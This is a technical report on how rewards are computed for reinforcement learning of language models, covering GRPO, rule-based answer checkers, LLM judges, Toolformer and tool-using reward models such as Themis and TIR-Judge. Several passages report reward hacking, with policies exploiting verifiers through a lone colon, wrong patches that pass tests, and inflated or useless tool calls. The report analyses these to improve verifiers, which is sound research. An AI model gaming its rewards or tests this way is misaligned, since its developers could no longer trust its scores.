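# Computing Rewards for Language Models with Tools and Self-Verification

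## Rewards computed by a program, and where exact answers run out

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model writes an answer, a procedure gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A few lines of code can score an arithmetic answer, but not a biography, a piece of advice or a large change to someone's software. For such tasks, researchers have turned to procedures that gather evidence with outside tools and to language models prompted to check answers, often their own.

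In this report, the policy is the language model being trained. A response is one complete output from the policy for a prompt, and a response sampled during training is also called a rollout. A reward is the number a response receives. A verifier is any procedure that takes a prompt and a response and returns a verdict or a score, and a judge is a verifier that is a language model.

### One training step, worked by hand

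A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Training uses this variation. At each step, the algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, obtains a reward for each, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better responses more probable and those in the worse ones less probable.

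"Better" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second model and compared each response with the others to the same prompt. Their algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, response i gets the advantage

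$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around that average.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and four sampled responses end in 408, 398, 418 and 408. The first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 if we average the squared deviations over all four responses, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are then +1, −1, −1 and +1.

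GRPO then applies a response's advantage to every token in it. It therefore reinforces a clumsy step on the way to 408 as much as the good steps around it, and discourages a sound step on the way to 398. Over many samples these errors mostly average out, because sound steps appear more often in correct responses. GRPO keeps each update small by clipping how far the probabilities may move and penalizing drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

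If all four responses are right, the mean is 1, every deviation is zero, and so is every advantage. The advantages are also zero if all four are wrong. In both cases the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Such a group takes as much computing as any other but gives the policy no training signal, because a reward is useful to GRPO only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that these groups are common even when the verifier is correct, and that one GRPO variant, DAPO, discards them.

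GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. For example, if a group's rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the one correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58.

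### Checks that a program can make

Before 2024 the reward for a chatbot usually came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the policy trains against its predictions. Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, kept the training objective and replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed number if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. They named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. (Their fixed number was 10, and they trained with PPO. Under GRPO the choice would hardly matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.)

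Matching a number is the simplest check. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the Tulu function takes the last number in the response and compares it with the reference answer, a known correct answer stored with the problem. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's score on GSM8K's test questions from 84.3% to 87.6%.

The Chinese company DeepSeek achieved much larger gains with the same idea. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers sampled 16 responses per question and rewarded correct final answers and the use of a set format that separated the reasoning from the answer, but did not score the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) also grew longer, and the model went back to check earlier steps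 more often. Earlier work had elicited chains of thought with example solutions or a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", whereas here they developed because they led to rewarded answers.

For code, the check runs the program on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle confirms that every step of a proof follows by the rules of logic. This is about as strict as a check can be, but Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

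Answer-matching programs reject correct solutions more often than they accept incorrect ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overlooks this error and so is too generous to RLVR. It says RLVR's main advantage over RLHF is the absence of reward model error, and the only failure it names is a solution that passes the check without being right.

### Five tasks, from nearly exact to not exact at all

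An answer checker can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form. Rejecting a good response is called a false negative. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 known answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, then ran four answer checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Often, adding a full stop at the end was enough to make a checker reject an answer it had accepted. One checker also produced a false positive, meaning it accepted a bad response. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000.

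Xin's percentages are not error rates in training, because real models do not end half their answers with stray punctuation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on responses that models had written. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average they recognised only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on a harder problem set. A checker of this kind cannot match "3 hours" to a reference answer of "180 minutes". The checkers also recognised a smaller share of correct answers when stronger models wrote them, which is a problem for a method meant to make models stronger.

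Programmers can patch such cases one at a time, but formulas have too many equivalent forms to cover them all this way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard checker rejecting −4in because the reference answer is written −4ni.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt with several requirements: write exactly three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". Many texts would satisfy it, so there is no reference answer. Code can test all three conditions, but prompts often add others that it cannot test, such as changing the meaning or answering a substantive question. A single pass-or-fail verdict is also too coarse. If every response in a GRPO group misses one requirement, all of them score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, although some responses came much closer than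 others.

A long factual answer is hard to score by matching it against a stored reference. A biography of a chemist might contain thirty statements, all true except one that gives the wrong year for a prize. Another biography could be just as good and share hardly a sentence with the first. Matching would penalise every true statement that the reference leaves out, and would probably miss the wrong year.

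**Advice.** A question such as how to tell a friend bad news has no list of facts that an answer must get right. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, calls writing "extremely unverifiable". DeepSeek used reward models for its general prompts instead, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because the policy began to exploit them with longer training.

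**An agent's work on a codebase.** An agent is a model that acts over many steps, such as opening files, editing them and running commands. Tests can check its work, but a test covers only what its author thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software with tests for the repairs. An attacker program that tried repeatedly found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Because the attacker was searching for such patches, the figure measures how many test suites can be exploited, and an ordinary agent would exploit them less often. A policy under training falls somewhere in between, since it is rewarded whenever it happens to find a wrong patch that passes.

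### A language model compares the response with a reference answer

The smallest step beyond fixed rules is to keep the reference answer and change only how the policy's answer is compared with it. A judge receives the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and replies "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". Its task is easier than the policy's because it does not have to solve the problem.

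Aggarwal and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on problems with answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They first collected 200 cases in which math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, disagreed with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Two annotators judged each case, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both annotators agreed. The annotators sided with o3 in 94.05% of these and with math-verify in 5.95%. Because the sample contained only disagreements, these figures don't measure math-verify's accuracy on ordinary answers, but they do show which of the two to believe when they differ. The reported precision and recall also imply that math-verify made both kinds of error on these complicated formulas, wrongly accepting 88 answers and wrongly rejecting 70.

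In the more important experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO on two sets of problems and with three verifiers. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, many with short numerical answers. The Principia Collection is their own set of 248,748 problems with complicated answers. Before training, the model averaged 13.31 points across eight tests.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Agreement with annotators on the 168 cases | Average after training on DeepScaleR | Average after training on Principia |
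|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (small model fine-tuned to compare answers) | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large general model with a prompt) | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier changed results by less than two points when answers were short, but it determined whether training worked at all when they were complicated. On the complicated answers, training with general-verifier left the model worse than before. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can seriously harm training. The table also suggests that a verifier's agreement on a fixed set of cases is a poor guide to how well it works in training, since math-verify had by far the lowest agreement but produced a better model than general-verifier.

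One possible explanation is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its computed reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. One such approval is a false positive, but it would be reward hacking if training then led the policy to answer everything with a colon. Huang and colleagues found that some judges fine-tuned to compare answers were more accurate than general models on stored examples but easier to exploit once a policy trained against them. Something similar may have happened with general-verifier, though we can't tell from the scores alone.

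The winning row also warrants some caution, because GPT-OSS-120B, rather than a human, wrote the reference answers in the Principia Collection. It attempted each problem eight times and kept an answer that at least five attempts shared. The same model then judged whether the policy's answers matched. The policy could in principle have learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's answers, including its mistakes. But the policy's score on AIME 2025, where the answers are plain numbers from a human competition, rose from 10.21 to 23.96, so most of the gain is probably real.

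Calling a large model for every response takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues ran the rules first and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check only the responses that the rules had rejected. The trained policy averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

### When there is no reference answer

All of this assumes a known correct answer. Aggarwal and colleagues write the judge's score as r(x, y_ref, y), where x is the prompt, y_ref is the reference answer and y is the response. The biography and the advice have no y_ref, so the verifier is given only x and y and must get any other information it needs from another source.

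A verifier can also get evidence from outside the model by using tools. A tool call is text that requests a result from another program, and the system then adds that result to the model's context. A verifier with tools can search for the year a chemist won a prize, redo a calculation, or open the file that an agent reports having changed. The main advantage is that this evidence does not depend on what the policy has learned. But the verifier has to choose the right thing to look up and read the result correctly, and searches can return useless or false information.

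The reward can also come from a model's own knowledge and reading ability, using a prompt that asks whether the response is correct or does what the user wanted. This works even when there is nothing to look up, as with advice. When the model that checks the response also wrote it, this is called self-verification. It saves running a second model, but a model that wrote a wrong year because it had learned the wrong year will probably approve it too. A judge can also combine the two methods by making tool calls before it gives its verdict.

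Tool use and self-verification were first used to improve a model's answers, and only later to compute rewards. Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, trained a model to call tools to improve its own text, and the first self-verification prompts had a model recheck its work to give the user a better answer. Errors matter more when these methods compute rewards. A check that wrongly approves an answer does limited harm when the answer goes to one reader, but if the same check supplies the reward, training makes the model produce more answers of that kind.

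## How Toolformer learned which tool calls help

A verifier that checks dates by searching must predict when a search would help and choose a query. Before 2023, researchers mostly taught this skill with large numbers of human demonstrations or with prompts written for a single task. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model make its own training examples. They wrote a handful of demonstrations for each tool, had the model insert tool calls into ordinary web text, and kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict.

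### A tool call is a piece of text

Toolformer writes its calls in square brackets in the middle of a sentence, like this:

`Pittsburgh is also known as [QA("What other name is Pittsburgh known by?") → Steel City] the Steel City.`

QA is a question-answering tool. The model writes everything up to the arrow. The program running the model then pauses it, sends the question to the tool, inserts the answer and a closing bracket, and lets the model continue. Any tool will work if its input and output can be written as text. Toolformer had five: the question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator for the four basic operations, a translator into English, and a calendar that returns the current date.

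### Sampling calls and filtering them

For each tool, the researchers gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a prompt containing an instruction to add calls to a text and a few worked examples. At each position in a new text, the model assigns a probability to the bracket that opens a call. By default, the researchers kept up to five positions with the highest probabilities above 5%, and sampled up to five calls at each.

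In the Pittsburgh example, one sampled call asks for the city's other name and another asks which country the city is in. The tool answers both correctly, with "Steel City" and "United States", but only the first answer helps to complete the sentence. To tell the two apart without human labels, Schick and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the rest of the text:

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1})$$

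Here x₁ to x_n are the tokens of the text, i is the position of the call, and p_M is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. The extra text z goes in front of the whole passage because the model has not yet been trained on text with calls in the middle of a sentence. The loss L_i is high when the model gives the real continuation a low probability.

The weights w determine how many tokens after a call count in the filter. They are proportional to max(0, 1 − 0.2t), where t is the distance from the call. This gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first five tokens and 0 for the rest. Dividing by their sum, 3, makes the weights add up to one, so the first token gets a third of the weight and the fifth gets a fifteenth. A call therefore has to come right before the words it helps to predict.

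The researchers kept a call c_i with result r_i only if

$$\min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\; L_i(e(c_i,\varepsilon))\big) - L_i(e(c_i,r_i)) \;\ge\; \tau_f$$

where ε is an empty text, e(c_i, ε) is the call without its result, e(c_i, r_i) is the call with its result, and τ_f is a threshold, normally 1.0. The table applies this to Pittsburgh with invented probabilities, counting each word as one token.

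| Text placed in front | "the" | "Steel" | "City" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Other-name question, no answer | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Other-name question, "Steel City" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Country question, no answer | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Country question, "United States" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The loss in the first row is 0.231 + 1.043 + 0.045, or about 1.32, and most of it comes from the word "Steel". For the other-name question, the smaller of the two losses without an answer is 1.21. Subtracting 0.20 leaves 1.01, so the call just passes. The country question scores 1.32 − 1.39 = −0.07 and fails.

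Toolformer compares with the unanswered question as well as with no call at all because the question itself can reveal the words that follow. When the model writes its calls, the prompt contains the whole text, including the words that come after the call. The model could therefore write "Is Pittsburgh called the Steel City?", and that question alone would make "Steel" likely. Taking the minimum of the two losses means that a call gets credit only for what the tool's answer adds.

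A threshold of 1.0 is fairly strict. Because the weights add up to one, a call has to multiply the probabilities of the following tokens by about 2.7 on average (a weighted geometric mean). At this threshold, more than a million documents yielded only 994 examples with useful calculator calls. The researchers lowered it to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which gave them 3,680 calculator examples. Wikipedia search produced 60,974 examples even at 1.0.

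Finally, the researchers inserted the remaining calls into the original texts and fine-tuned GPT-J on them with standard next-token prediction. With tool calls switched off, the resulting model was as good at predicting ordinary text as a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on web text without calls.

### How much the tools helped

On ASDiv, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 7.5% for plain GPT-J to 40.4% for Toolformer. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. On T-REx, where the model completes a factual statement, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 53.5%, compared with 39.8% for GPT-3. When the researchers blocked tool calls, Toolformer scored 14.8% on ASDiv and 34.9% on T-REx, so most of the improvement came from the tools. Much of the improvement on T-REx came from the question-answering tool, which was another language model with a search system, trained to answer factual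 questions.

Schick and colleagues describe a model that decides for itself when to call a tool, but in their tests that decision depended heavily on a setting. The program started a call whenever the opening bracket was among the ten most likely next tokens. Under the usual rule, which requires the bracket to be the most likely token, the model called a tool on 40.3% of T-REx examples and scored 47.8%. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, it called a tool on only 8.5% of examples and scored 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it scored with no calls. The top-ten setting raised the WebQuestions figures to 100% and 26.3%. The model seems to have learned how to write a useful call better than it learned when to make one. It did learn something about timing, though, since under the usual rule the T-REx examples on which it made no call were ones where it did better than average without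 help.

### The filter is a reward for tool calls

The left-hand side of the inequality is a reward that the model computes for each tool call without human labels. The next few words of the text serve as the reference answer. Toolformer uses this reward more simply than GRPO does. It removes calls that score below the threshold from the training data, but it doesn't train the model to avoid them.

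The reward measures how much more predictable a tool call makes the text that follows, which usually goes along with usefulness. Schick and colleagues list ten calls with their scores. A search about a war memorial scored 5.49. Its result named the memorial's builder, Sir Richard Assheton, and his name came next in the text. But in a text headed "Catch this fast train to success!", a search returned an article about a pop song called "Fast Train" and scored 0.92. That is higher than a helpful translation (0.70) and a helpful calendar call (0.33), so no single threshold would sort these calls correctly. Schick and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, and ten calls are too few to show how often the filter errs. The researchers also suggest that a few useless calls in the training data may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly.

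A deeper problem is that the filter favors tool calls that help predict the text as written, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a web page says that Pittsburgh is also known as the Windy City, which is Chicago's nickname. If the tool is asked for Pittsburgh's nickname, it still answers "Steel City". That answer doesn't help predict "Windy", so the filter discards the call, even though the question is sensible and the answer is correct. A call to a broken tool that answered "Windy City" would pass. Similarly, a correct calculation fails if the page's author got the sum wrong.

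This matters little for Toolformer's purpose if most of the web text is accurate, but it would make a fact-checker useless, because a fact-checker has to determine whether the text is true. A verifier that uses tools must instead take the tool's result as the standard and score the text against it.

### From single calls to whole trajectories

Toolformer can't use one tool's output as another tool's input. The researchers sampled every call independently, so the training data contained no chains, and in tests they allowed at most one call per input to stop the model from calling tools in an endless loop. One test set has questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. The best approach is to get the date from the calendar and then ask about that date, but Toolformer used the calendar on only 0.2% of these questions. It also couldn't rephrase a search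 that had returned nothing useful, and its filter didn't account for how much computation a call takes.

Researchers now usually teach tool use by reinforcement learning on whole trajectories, the full sequences of reasoning, calls and results that lead to an answer. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for chemistry questions that need about three calls each. In one, the model looks up a compound's number in a database and passes it to a second tool, which returns the molecular weight. The model can't guess the number, so it has to read the first result before writing the second call. Training runs the real tools, compares five trajectories per question with GRPO, and updates the model only on tokens it wrote, not on the tools' results. If a call fails, the model sees the error message and can try again, which Toolformer's data gave no practice in doing.

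The reward compares the model's calls with a stored list of correct ones. One version measured only recall, the share of the correct calls that the model made. Extra calls did not lower this reward, and Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, learned to make 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed. About half were repeats, and in 97% of cases the model reached its call limit without giving an answer.

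The fix was to also count precision, the share of the model's calls that are correct. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a question needs three calls and the model makes 18, including the right three. Recall is 1, but precision is only 3/18, so F1 is 0.29. When trained on F1, the model averaged 3.06 calls per question and always finished.

Even this reward never looks at the final answer. When Dariani and colleagues applied it to a Llama model that they had already fine-tuned on correct trajectories, its choice of tools improved slightly, while the share of its answers that a judge accepted fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. (For Qwen the share rose, from 65.5% to 68.5%.)

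### What happens when the reward pays for calls

Rewarding only the final answer requires no stored list of correct calls, but a model trained this way may stop using its tools. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a model that could zoom in on parts of an image to answer questions about spatial layout. Its accuracy rose to 59.2% while the share of responses that used the zoom fell to about 2%. A model that never had the zoom reached 58.1%, so the tool helped little here by the end of training. Kim and colleagues argue that early zooming helped the model learn, but a gap of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

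In the same experiments, adding a bonus for tool use kept the model zooming constantly and brought only marginal gains in accuracy. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, designed a more careful bonus for an agent that operates desktop software. It rewarded only calls that ran without error and could change something, and it rewarded each distinct call only once. Within 23 training steps, tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on tasks kept out of training did not change. The agent had learned to make calls that ran but achieved nothing. None of its 23 find-and-replace calls with search patterns had the intended effect, and the software reported success even when a pattern matched no text.

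Giving a bonus for tool calls only when the answer is also correct doesn't prevent unnecessary calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested such a bonus, worth 0.1, and the model made more calls both on questions it could already answer without the tool and on those it couldn't. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that, under a similar reward, often wrote its answer before calling the tools. By contrast, the first reward in *S1-VL* (2026) gave full marks for tool use to responses with no calls, and the model learned to avoid tools.

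Toolformer's filter did not have this weakness, because it credited a call only with the difference its result made. Some recent rewards bring back part of that idea by taking into account whether a call was needed. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems whose stored solutions show where a calculation is required. They rewarded calculator calls on those problems and discouraged them elsewhere. One model scored 85.96% on GSM8K with this reward component and 81.74% without it, so rewarding calls can improve answers if the reward depends on need.

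Most tasks have no stored solution that shows which calls are necessary. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead has a language model judge whether each call is necessary. The method subtracts a penalty for unnecessary calls and gives no reward for the rest, so extra calls never increase the reward. The judge receives the question, the name of the tool and the input to the call, but not the result. It can therefore detect a web search made for a mathematics problem, but not a sensible search that found nothing useful.

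## Reward models and judges that call tools

Toolformer called tools to improve its own text. When researchers gave tools to verifiers, they started with the reward models that RLHF already used.

### The ordinary reward model

An ordinary reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the model's parameters. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l), by minimizing the pairwise ranking loss

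$$L_{RM} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all pairs and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the two scores raises the loss to 1.31. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 4 doesn't mean that a response is true, only that the model expects people to prefer it to one that scores 3.

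The model computes this number in one pass, without writing any steps. It can't run a program to see whether it works, do long arithmetic reliably or look up yesterday's weather. *OpenReward* (2025), which adds search to a reward model, argues that a model limited to its own memory tends to judge by fluency, structure and length. Some reward models rely on these features so much that they score worse than guessing. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested several on the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. ArmoRM chose the correct response 34.6% of the time, and a model with 70 billion parameters did so 25.1% of the time.

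### Themis writes out its checks before it gives a score

Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, gave a reward model seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google search and Wikipedia search. They called the model Themis and built it on Vicuna-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

Suppose the question is what the weather was in New York on 24 June 2023, and the response is "sunny". Themis first writes a thought that it should check the weather record. It then writes an action, a call to the weather service with the city and date. The service's reply goes into the context as an observation. Themis can repeat these steps with another tool before writing a rationale that compares the evidence with the response. Finally, an output layer turns all of this into a single number, the reward.

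The training loss adds the text-writing stages to the ranking loss:

$$L_{total} = L_{RM} + \alpha\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L_{tool(t)} + \beta\,L_{obs(t)}\big) + \omega\,L_{rat}\Big)$$

T is the number of tool calls. L_tool trains the model to write thoughts and calls, L_obs to predict the tools' outputs, and L_rat to write the rationale. The researchers set α to 1; setting it to 0 would produce an ordinary reward model. β and ω are switches set to 0 or 1. GPT-4 wrote the thoughts, calls and rationales that Themis learned to imitate, and people ran the tools.

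Li and colleagues tested Themis on 1,469 pairs of answers, counting how often the better answer got the higher score. They compared it with an ordinary reward model built on Vicuna-7B and trained on the same pairs. They trained each model in the table on the data for all the tools together.

| Tool | Source of the wrong answers | Ordinary reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | altered by rule | 84.0% | 100% |
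| Weather | altered by rule | 83.5% | 100% |
| Calendar, then weather | altered by rule | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| Code interpreter | programs that fail their tests | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Calculator | GPT-4 | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Translator | GPT-4 | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia search | GPT-4 | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | people's choices between two answers | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| All pairs | | 75.6% | 93.3% |

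Translation accounts for about two thirds of the overall gain. On the other pairs, accuracy rises from 86.4% to 93.9%. The ordinary model's 33.7% on translation is odd, because guessing would give 50% and reversing its verdicts would give 66.3%. Something about the wrong answers must have led it to prefer them.

On the weather pairs, the ordinary model was right 83.5% of the time, even though a model can't know whether it rained in Aleppo on a particular day without a weather record. The altered answers probably contained implausible values or some other trace of how the researchers made them. Themis's 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because the correct answers came from the same weather service that Themis called.

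GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for half of the test, with instructions to make them hard to tell from the right ones. Such pairs measure whether a verifier can find a deliberate error. They are weaker evidence of whether it can find the mistakes a policy makes on its own, particularly once training has pushed the policy toward mistakes the verifier misses.

Only the Google pairs came from people choosing between two existing answers, and Themis did worse on them than the ordinary model. Li and colleagues blame the variety of sources, especially Reddit, whose topics overlap with those of the other tools. A result that supports this is that a Themis trained on the search data alone scored 76.1%, compared with 65.1% for its ordinary counterpart. The drop in mixed training also amounts to only ten of the 134 Google pairs. With more training data from the same source and a larger test set of about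 2,400 pairs, Themis led by 69.5% to 66.7%. The gain is still modest, and one likely reason is that people often prefer one long answer to another because it is clearer or more complete, which a search can't determine.

The researchers also altered the tools' replies, for example by changing "Sunny" to "Raining", which made the original answer wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly, so Themis bases its scores on what the tools return, and would presumably rely just as much on a false search result.

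On data other than its own, Themis seems to do little better than guessing. It scored between 48.0% and 49.5% on the datasets that Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) used in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They acknowledge that their set-up may have been at fault, partly because Themis's code tool needs unit tests, which their data lacked. But You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, also ran the released code on three standard tests and found accuracy between 50.2% and 52.0%.

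### Adding separate checks to a preference score

Peng and colleagues left the reward model as it was and added the results of separate checks to its score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{RM}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

A language model acting as a router reads the prompt x and chooses a set of checks, A_x. The result of check i is a_i, and the weights λ and w_i are all set to 1.

Two checks were available. The factuality check takes two responses, lists the facts on which they differ, gathers evidence about those facts, and scores each response 0 or 1. Checking only these differences takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. The instruction check finds requirements such as a length limit, writes a short Python test for each, runs the tests, and averages the results.

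Suppose, with invented numbers, that response A has a preference score of 0.7, gets a disputed date wrong and meets one of two requirements. Its total is 0.7 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.2. Response B has a preference score of 0.5 but gets the date right and meets both requirements, so its total is 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.

With GPT-4o mini running the checks, accuracy averaged 72.5% over three tests, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. In this version, GPT-4o mini supplied the evidence for the factuality check from memory, without searching. When Peng and colleagues connected it to Google, the average fell to 70.3%, and accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. They suspect irrelevant search results caused the drop. Much of the benefit evidently came from directing the model to the disputed facts, since accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 73.1% to 54.0% when the researchers replaced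 the factuality check with a single request for a score.

The combined score also produced better training data. Peng and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Training on pairs chosen by the combined score raised accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions from 54.8% to 55.3%, while training on pairs chosen by ArmoRM's score lowered it to 51.6%.

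### TIR-Judge learns to write its own tests

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a judge, TIR-Judge, for correct verdicts and left it to learn how to use a Python interpreter. Themis, by contrast, copied GPT-4's tool calls, and Peng's checks follow a fixed procedure. TIR-Judge writes some reasoning and a program, reads the program's output, and repeats these steps until it gives a verdict. It can score one response (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or pick the best of several (listwise).

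One of their examples asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away, in English, entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The judge has to choose between two letters. TIR-Judge wrote a program that amounts to this, applied to each letter in turn:

```python
enough_os = letter.count("O") >= 40
all_capitals = letter == letter.upper()
```

Letter A had 58 capital O's and was all in capitals. Letter B had 60 but contained some lower-case words, so TIR-Judge correctly chose A. The program ignores lower-case o's, but this doesn't affect the result because any lower-case o already breaks the capitals rule. Qwen3-8B, the model that the researchers trained to make TIR-Judge, tried to count the O's by reading. It got 23 for A and 20 for B, concluded that both had failed, and then chose B, wrongly treating 20 as more than 23.

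During training, each judgement earned the reward

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

R_c is 1 if the verdict agrees with the stored label and 0 otherwise. In pointwise scoring, the verdict agrees if the judge gives the preferred response the higher score. R_t is 1 if every program ran without error and the judge made no more than three calls. R_f is 1 if the output has the required format. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so a correct verdict earns 1 or 0.1. A wrong verdict earns 0 however well the judge used its tool, which avoids rewarding calls that achieve nothing.

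Xu and colleagues trained the judge with DAPO, which computes advantages as GRPO does. Suppose four judgements of the same pair earn 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, where the second reached the right verdict after a program crashed. The mean is 0.275 and the standard deviation 0.42, so the advantages are +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65. Training discourages the crashed judgement about two-thirds as strongly as the wrong ones. But if the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the crashed judgement an advantage of +1.73. The judge can therefore learn from correct verdicts that involved a crash early on, and training discourages them once it also reaches correct verdicts without one.

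For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, R_f is 1 only if the judge calls no tool, so a correct verdict reached with Python earns 0.1 instead of 1. This discourages pointless programs, but the rule is crude because it also discourages the judge from using Python to count words when a helpfulness prompt asks for exactly 200.

### Where TIR-Judge gained

Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 6.4% pointwise and 7.7% pairwise over judges that reason only in text, though the gains vary widely by subject. The table gives pairwise accuracy on PPE Correctness, a collection of tests. RM-R1 is a text-only judge with 7 billion parameters. The TIR-Judge shown has 8 billion parameters and learned without demonstrations from a stronger model.

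| Subject of the pairs | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with Python, no extra training | RM-R1 | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 94.0% |
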